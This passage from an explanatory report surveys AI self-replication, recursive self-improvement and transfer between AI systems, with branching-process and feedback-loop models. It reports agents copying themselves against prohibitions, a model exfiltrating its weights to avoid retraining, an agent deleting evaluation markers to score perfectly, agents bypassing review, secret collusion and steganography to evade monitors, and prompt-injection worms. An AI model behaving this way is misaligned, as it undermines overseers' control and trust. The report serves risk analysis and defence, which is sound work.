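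Copies can also learn from their predecessors. When each generation of a 9-billion-parameter model could read notes from earlier ones, its success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Hintze points out that a system that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve, because there are no inherited differences for selection to work on. Notes are an easy way to pass on improvements without changing the weights.

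### Do agents copy themselves unasked?

In all of these experiments, people had given the agents the task of copying themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents an ordinary job instead. Each agent managed an online service on a group of connected machines and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. Its instructions did not include copying itself, but it could start more copies of its own service with a standard command. The researchers ran ten trials per model and counted the copies.

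Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over the ten trials and never more than the job required. Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded the requirement in every trial. Both restored the service every time, so a test that recorded only success would have rated them the same. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the 21 models they studied had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Models that reasoned before acting overshot less. Qwen3-32B overshot in 80% of trials with reasoning on and in all of them with it off.

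"Uncontrolled replication" is a strong term for what happened in this task. Starting extra copies is the normal way to handle heavy demand, and the operators had given the agents the means to do it. Making 66 copies when 20 would have been enough is wasteful, but it is not an escape, because the copies stayed on the operators' own machines.

In a variant of the experiment that bears more directly on loss of control, the researchers told the agents not to use the machines' resources, which conflicted with keeping the service fast. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained in the original experiment, still copied itself in all ten trials. A model's restraint in normal use is evidently a poor guide to whether it will obey a prohibition that interferes with its task.

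Zhang and colleagues also had agents maintain a service under threat of termination. In a 2026 follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an automated process regularly shuts down some of the agent's services to reclaim resources. In the earlier experiment, an agent could keep its service available by expanding it in place. In the follow-up, that may not be enough, so copying itself elsewhere becomes a way to survive. This design is closer to the situation Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, although the agent still has a job that gives it a reason to stay online.

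Other researchers have produced more worrying behaviour by setting up specific situations. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, described by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. However, AISI had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its evaluations by December 2025. Whether a model tries to copy itself seems to depend heavily on the situation, and for now an outbreak is more likely to start with a person giving the instruction. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were also more concerned about criminals using self-replicating agents than about AI acting alone.

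### Would the copies survive?

Suppose one copy is running on a stranger's machine. Each copy makes new copies at an average rate of *a* per day, and people remove each copy at a rate of *b* per day. The expected number of copies after *t* days is e^((a − b)t), which grows without limit if *a* is above *b*, while the population dies out if *a* is below *b*.

With invented rates of *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, a single starting copy leads to an expected e³, or about 20, copies after 30 days. Yet there is an 83% chance that the starting copy and all its descendants eventually die out.

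To see why, let *q* be the probability that a copy and all its descendants disappear. The next thing that happens to the copy is either removal, with probability 0.5/1.1 = 5/11, or a new copy, with probability 6/11. In the second case there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So:

q = 5/11 + (6/11)q²

The solutions are 1 and 5/6, and when *a* is larger than *b* the smaller one is correct. In general the chance of extinction is *b*/*a*.

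The average of 20 copies is misleading because hardly any outbreak is close to it. By day 30, about 83% of outbreaks have ended, and the rest have about 115 copies on average. Most single escapes would therefore fail early, perhaps without anyone noticing. But if somebody released ten copies on separate machines, the chance that all ten lines died out would be only about 16%. If defenders could raise *b* from 0.5 to 0.7, every outbreak would eventually end. They would only have to remove copies faster than the copies multiply, not find them all at once.

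### What sets the two rates in practice

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct class of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. How well the agents acquire resources determines *a*, and how well they evade shutdown determines *b*.

Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, which would allow dozens of copies a day if suitable machines were plentiful. Such machines are limited, so *a* depends mostly on how fast an agent can find or pay for more of them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, so *a* was roughly 0.4 a day if no copies were lost. That was on a small network full of weaknesses, which the worm was gradually using up. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on cheap devices might double within days. TechRadar reports that a replicator might also earn money by selling its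 work on a freelancing site, and customers may not care who did the job.

Much less is known about *b*. Palisade's experiment could not measure *b* because its targets had no defenders. One clue is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which Air and colleagues give as 10 days, citing the security firm Mandiant. If people removed copies at a steady rate and the median copy lasted 10 days, *b* would be about 0.07 a day, far too low to stop a worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested.

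But that figure comes from ordinary intruders, who can avoid attracting attention. A replicator that carries its own weights has to transfer them to each new machine, which means moving about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. O'Reilly thinks this would almost certainly expose it on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues reply that firms that work with AI routinely move such large files, and that the agents they tested used several transfer methods, so there was no single pattern to look for.

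TechRadar reports that faster copying makes a replicator easier to detect, because it produces more traffic that defenders can spot. A worm in television boxes might spread slowly but go unnoticed, since few people monitor what those devices send.

What a copy depends on may matter most. If a thousand agents all rent the same commercial model, its provider may be able to stop them together by closing their accounts. This favours the defenders, because the example assumes that copies disappear one at a time. A developer may similarly be able to stop copies of a closed model running in its own data centre, which fits METR's finding that the agents of early 2026 could not have held out against a company determined to shut them down. If the copies use open weights on hijacked hardware, *b* depends on thousands of separate owners, many of whom will not know they have anything to remove.

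## Can AI systems improve themselves?

AI systems already improve parts of their own software, and they do a growing share of the work on the models that will replace them. But people still decide what to work on. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also thought it unclear how much AI speeds up research, because companies do not report this systematically.

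*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems ranging from those that revise their own answers to those that conduct AI research. The most important distinction for a regulator is whether the improvement changes an agent's software, a model's weights, or the next model.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

The best-known agent that edits its own code is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues. The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's older idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for ordinary software, so Zhang's team tested each change instead.

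The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, proposes a change based on the log of a task that agent failed, and has the agent make the change in its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems. It joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent, because weak versions sometimes have strong descendants. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%. The model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gain came from using it better, for example through improved tools for viewing and editing files.

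The system also learned to cheat on its evaluation. In one experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop making up the output of tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect made-up output.

Testing every change takes a lot of resources. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers presented Dream-RSI, a system meant to reduce that testing. It builds simulators from the records of an agent's earlier searches, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The agent can then try thousands of search strategies without repeating the experiments. The simulators may be wrong about areas those searches didn't cover.

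### Models that update their own weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a small model read a passage and write notes on what it implied. A program then trained the model on those notes, and the researchers asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. They rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers, and its score rose from about 33% to 47%. Training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, worked slightly less well.

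A serious drawback of the method is that the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it absorbed new ones. This worries safety testers for a different reason than an agent that edits its tools, because an inspector can read edited code but cannot yet tell from a set of weights what else the last update changed. The tester would have to run the tests again.

### AI that works on the next model

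Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose and test algorithms. Playtech.ro reports that it sped up one piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by about 1%. Gemini thus helped to train Gemini, but the gain from this one cycle was very small.

AI can also take on more open-ended work. In one Anthropic experiment, people chose an unsolved safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and gave it to a team of Claude agents. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. That is about ten times what two people work in a week, so the agents' advantage was partly that Anthropic could run many of them at once.

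According to Mint, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

Agents like these create a security problem well before they can work alone. Sarma and colleagues point out that the agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who took over one of the agents could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

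### Why companies disagree about whether it has begun

Companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Mint found that some use the term whenever feedback from AI helps improve a model, while others mean AI that improves models entirely by itself. Self-improvement in the first sense began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. No AI system yet meets the second definition, which is the one Anthropic uses.

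Older writers on AI self-improvement had a different kind of system in mind. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a 2007 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Gemini and Claude are not seed AIs. They help with a research process that also involves a company's staff, data centres and money, and that process is what improves.

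Two companies could therefore work in exactly the same way, and one could announce that recursive self-improvement is under way while the other denied it. Elon Musk said in March that every Grok model "is built by the one before it", then added that the process was not yet fully automated. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also describes observers interpreting today's research differently, with some seeing the early stages of I. J. Good's loop and others seeing people use new tools in a fairly mundane way.

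Better AI makes AI research faster, but the research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

### A model of the feedback loop

Let software efficiency be the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Suppose each doubling of all the research effort so far yields *r* doublings of efficiency, and suppose AI supplies the effort. To double efficiency, total effort must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI is now twice as efficient, so the same hardware supplies research effort twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore:

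2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is about 0.87 when *r* is 1.25, and about 1.19 when *r* is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 24.0 |
| 6th | 6.0 | 12 | 28.5 |

With *r* at 1.25, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the sixth takes half as long as the first. The doubling times add up to a little under eight years, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. That is impossible, so one of the assumptions must fail before then. This is Good's intelligence explosion in its simplest form. With *r* at 0.8, models keep improving but ever more slowly, even though AI does all the research, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

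Progress could still be fast with a low *r*, because automation could also shorten the first doubling. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research says that perhaps a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. If this cut the first doubling from a year to a month, six doublings, a 64-fold gain, would fit into the first ten months even with *r* at 0.8. The article cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest progress could become two to 20 times faster, while Davidson thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible.

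The model also treats *r* as fixed, but *r* would presumably fall as software approached the best that the hardware allows. An explosion could then fade out after a few doublings or after many.

### What could hold it back

People may still have to do some of the work. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do all but 10% of it instantly. The project still takes ten days, so research gets at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. If the AI does its share ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 19 days, which is about five times faster. This limit is called Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude wrote code so quickly that human review became the slowest step.

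This limit holds only while people keep their share of the work. If AI took over most of the reviewing as well and left people with 2%, the maximum would rise from ten to 50. Proposed waiting periods before a new model helps build the next one would deliberately impose a similar limit.

Computing power is the other constraint. AI systems that do research can come up with ideas quickly, but they need processors both to run and to test those ideas. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them, research can at most double in speed. In one of three futures Anthropic has sketched, shortages of chips or energy slow progress down. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening in progress so far. That is fairly weak evidence, since a curve can look exponential for a long time before it levels off.

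AI could also loosen this limit by choosing experiments better. If it learned as much from half as many experiments, the maximum speed-up in the example above would rise from twofold to fourfold.

### How much of the work AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rated AI's role in its own research and development on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

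Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate what another copy of itself contributed or miss work that leaves no written record. Similarly, Epoch AI has started listing the tasks that make up AI research because people otherwise tend to extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure.

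The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Its help with the other tasks could add much more than that, or little if people spend the time they save on checking.

### Do faster programmers mean faster research?

By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR (2026) estimates how much this would increase research output. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, then in a standard economic model, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or 2.83. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Even this may be too high, because AI tends to write longer programs than people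 do and makes it easy to produce code of little value. If half of the new code were padding, the 2.83 estimate would fall to 2.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In the spring, a typical respondent to an internal survey claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the smaller figure is very unlikely if it means that staff work four times as fast at everything. In that case, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for employees who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings.

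One reason to distrust such reports is an experiment METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, but METR could not simply repeat the experiment. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from the tools were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small.

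### Are the models themselves improving faster?

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by looking at the results of the research instead of how the work is done. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

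METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

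METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out other human contributions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. So a single good idea can speed up progress for a while, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

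Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Confidential versions sometimes differ from public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but said in its private report that it was plausible the true figure was higher.

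In September Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, also described a speed-up, Playtech.ro reports. He said the company could already see a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, and as evidence he pointed to versions of Gemini released within weeks of one another. That evidence is weak, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

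In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He was probably using the looser definition, since he also said that Google would keep people overseeing the process. He gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*), so his statement is weaker evidence than METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on a measured trend.

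Another kind of measurement is pretraining loss, which OpenAI has published for several of its models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and it is far lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2.

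Models did get much better during the flat years, but OpenAI made most of that progress in later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. The sample of unseen text was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. The figures also don't show what caused the improvement. AI may have found better training methods, or OpenAI's staff may have returned to working on pretraining.

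None of these measurements gives a value for *r*. Anthropic's AI took over much more of the research during 2026, which would have sped up progress even if *r* were below 1. To tell whether *r* is above 1, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating once AI's share of the work and the computing power behind it stop growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

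## What can AI systems pass to one another?

A system that cannot improve itself may still gain from another system. Agents can exchange messages that help with their current task. They can pick up instructions from a text and spread that text to other agents. They can also acquire abilities or habits from one another, either through shared notes and tools or because a developer trains one model on another's output. In practice, "upgrading through other systems" nearly always means acquiring abilities in these ways, and people usually arrange it.

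### Agents that cooperate too well

Developers link agents so that they can divide up work, but the group can fail in many ways even when no agent is faulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperation would be better. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when rival sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. The paper also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops and abilities that only the group has. Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, which would miss these failures.

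Cooperation between agents can do harm even where people want it. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave agents separate jobs in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to any others. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. An agent that needed a change in another agent's file could no longer get it through the reviewer, but the agent that owned the file could still make it. Nobody had told the agents to help one another or rewarded them for it.

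They did so in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark and in 95% on a second one built from realistic code. In tasks that contained a trap, 43.7% of the favours broke something belonging to an absent team, although a safe way to help always existed. Choudhury and colleagues deliberately removed the reviewer, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in a company. But the agents broke no access rule and used no secret code, and a log of their messages would show one agent asking for help and another providing it.

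Some agents will also collude in secret when offered the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had models play a bluffing game and a game about a shared resource, and offered them a secret channel to one other player. They told the models that the channel was unfair to everyone else. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when the offer didn't mention the unfairness, Claude accepted every time and Qwen 58% of the time.

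That reversal is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a model that hasn't been told an offer is unfair has less reason to refuse it. But a tester who describes the offer as cheating may overestimate how often a model will refuse when nobody describes it that way. One model's firm refusal can also prevent most alliances. GPT-4.1 always accepted another secret tool, a strategic hint for two players, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude refused, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

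### Hidden messages

Agents that collude may have a reason to hide it. Suppose two trading agents each earn 10 points by working honestly and 3 more by sharing inside information, and a monitor deducts 5 points from agents it catches. Each agent then earns 8 points by colluding openly and 13 by colluding secretly. If training rewards points, it will favour secret collusion over honesty once the agents discover it, whether or not either has anything like an intention to deceive. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in general form.

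The researchers also tested whether models could use steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Both sides need a code, and agents under supervision can't openly agree on one. Two copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, settled on the same simple code without conferring about 56% of the time, but on the same complex code only about 16% of the time. They managed to pass a secret in front of an overseer in about 26% of attempts. In a separate test, GPT-4 was given inside information about a company and told to keep it secret. It refused to tell a user until the two had some knowledge in common that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked.

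A monitor could reword each message before delivering it. This would destroy a code that relies on spelling or word choice, but not one that relies on content. If two agents discuss the weather and then prices to mean "sell", any faithful rewording will preserve the signal. To remove it, the monitor would have to change what the agents talk about, which would often spoil their work.

In 2024 Motwani and colleagues thought that ordinary monitoring was probably enough, because the models of the time were poor at the more advanced ways of hiding messages. They also found that as models grew more capable, agents' ability to hide messages improved faster than overseers' ability to detect them, even when the overseer was as capable as the agents it watched. We therefore can't assume that ordinary monitoring is enough for the models of 2026.

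### Instructions that spread

An AI agent reads a lot of text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and other agents' messages. It receives this text in much the same form as its owner's instructions and sometimes follows instructions that somebody has planted in the text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the planted instructions include one to send the same text to other agents, it can spread like a computer worm.

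Researchers demonstrated such a worm in 2024 and called it Morris II, after the worm Robert Morris released in 1988. It spread through applications such as email assistants. One assistant reads an infected message and includes the text in its own email, which the next assistant then reads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a follow-up, Prompt Infection, in which the instructions passed directly between agents in a group. More recent experiments, including *AgentWorm* (2026), involve agents that keep files between sessions, so an instruction can outlast the conversation it arrived in.

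A prompt worm needs far fewer resources to spread than the self-copying systems described earlier. It is a piece of text that runs on the victim's own agent at the victim's expense, so it doesn't need to move any weights or find a graphics processor. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing for these agents, contrary to the common assumption in computer security that letting a program read something is safer than letting it write.

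Whether such a text spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them obey it. If an infected agent reaches 20 others and 3% obey, it infects 0.6 new agents on average. The outbreak then dies out after infecting an average of 2.5 agents, including the first (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5). If 10% obey, each infected agent infects two more on average, so the number of new infections doubles at every step. Model developers can reduce the share that obey. But if 5,000 agents read each post on a large forum, the text keeps spreading as long as more than one reader in 5,000 obeys and reposts it.

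### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum created by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, opened in late January 2026. It let AI agents post, comment and vote while people could only watch. More than 152,000 agents joined within days, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*. Some posts proposed a language for agents only, others proposed a new religion, and one called for a "total purge" of humanity.

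Much of this was probably staged. By 5 February the site listed more than 1.6 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 94 agents, Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody could tell whether an agent or a person had written a given post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for agents that acted without prompting, and could not trace any of the viral episodes to an agent that was clearly acting on its own. Timing is indirect evidence, so this result doesn't prove that people wrote the manifestos, but it removes the main reason to think agents came up with them.

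De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. A few posts got most of the attention, much as on human forums.

The duller posts are more useful for understanding what agents learn from one another. One agent advised others to build something useful overnight without first asking their owners. Another replied "stealing this" and added that its owner had just approved a nightly routine. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares such exchanges to programmers' use of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. If the reply was genuine, a habit passed from one agent to another through a few lines of text. Neither model's weights changed, and the owner could have removed the habit by deleting a note. But notes can still matter a good deal, as they did for the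 small replicators in Anthropic's experiment.

Moltbook was also a nearly ideal place to start a prompt worm. A Wiz researcher found that he could pose as any agent and edit any existing post, so an attacker could have turned a popular post into an instruction to every agent that read it. Many of these agents also served as personal assistants with access to their owners' accounts. Wiz helped the site fix the flaws. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

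### Learning from another model's answers

Among the ways to transfer abilities between AI systems, governments argue most about distillation. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" on them. Leading companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

Rivals can also distill a company's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately, so Anthropic has to spot the pattern across accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based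 Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says it greatly shortens development. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied this and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

A student model can gain only a limited amount from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice widespread in industry. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need a lot of computing power. It works best for preserving selected skills in a smaller model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried the review, also notes that distillation is not illegal.

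A developer chooses which of the teacher's answers to keep, so the student can pick up the teacher's skill at programming without its habit of refusing dangerous requests. A regulator who judges a model by the computing power its developer spent will underestimate it if some of its ability came from a model that took far more computing power to train. Because people decide what to transfer, a rule that forbade AI systems to upgrade themselves through other systems would not cover distillation unless it also applied to developers.

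### Traits that travel in unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody chose to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls, then trained a second copy of the same original model on the lists. This student showed a preference for owls when asked about its favourite animal. They called the effect subliminal learning.

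Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of internal values. The instruction to love owls shifts these values in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes. As the student learns to imitate those numbers, it learns nearly the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher, almost the whole effect disappeared. A different model represents owls differently, so it would learn nothing about them from the same numbers.

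A fondness for owls is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, got more serious traits across:

- **An ability.** They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, against 95% for the teacher.
- **A tendency to cheat.** One teacher nearly always tried to hack a chess program that it could not beat honestly. A student that saw only its number lists tried to do so in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.
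- **A hidden trigger.** Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number lists, its students did so 23.5% of the time, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name.

A person checking the number lists would have found nothing suspicious. Transfer between different models failed here too. A student built on Nemotron, a model from another family, learned nothing from the Qwen teacher about counting letters, although it learned the task well when the researchers taught it directly.

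Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full training because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard prompt as its training, but in only 13% when the prompt was missing. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA. For their chess and main trigger results, they gave the student the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which a rival usually can't obtain in full.

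*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a similar effect can occur when one model grades another's work during training, but only in some of the settings tested and not when the judge was built on a different model. On the evidence so far, subliminal learning is unlikely between competitors' models. It is more worth looking for within a company, where each model may help to train a closely related one.

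### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital models can share knowledge much better than people can. A teacher can only give a student sentences, which each carry very little information, while identical copies of a model can exchange changes to billions of weights. If thousands of copies each train on different data and then combine their changes, every copy gains what the others learned. Brains can't do this because no two have the same connections.

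The arithmetic is simple. Suppose *n* copies start from the same weights *w*, and each studies an equal amount of different material. Copy *i* works out *g*ᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase its errors. All the copies then move the opposite way, by a small step *s* times the average:

w_new = w − s(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

This is the same step a single model would have taken after studying all the material, and the copies remain identical, so they can repeat it. Developers already train large models this way, by spreading the work over many processors.

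This works only if the copies stay identical. If they train separately for a long time, their weights drift apart, and averaging those weights may produce a worse model than any of the originals. Developers do merge finished models by averaging weights, but this usually works only if the models were trained from the same starting model. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for copies of one company's model. There may be a great many of these because a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

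Copies that serve customers generally don't update their weights as they work. What one copy learns in a conversation reaches the others only if the developer saves the conversation and trains on it later. So the pooling Hinton describes mostly happens on the developer's own machines, when the developer chooses. That would change if companies let working copies learn continuously and combine the results, and week-old tests would then be a less reliable guide to what any copy can do.

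### Should people unplug agents they can't understand?

Eric Schmidt proposed that agents should not communicate in ways people don't understand. Treated as a rule about language, this limit is wrong in many ordinary cases.

| What one system passes to another | Can people read it? | Result under Schmidt's rule | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed or encrypted file | No | Unplug | The program or key that opens it |
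| A request for a favour that avoids review | Yes | Allow | The workflow rules and a record of actions |
| A code hidden in small talk | Apparently | Allow | Knowledge of the code, or signs of it in behaviour |
| Number lists from a cheating teacher | Yes | Allow | The origin of the data, and tests of the student |

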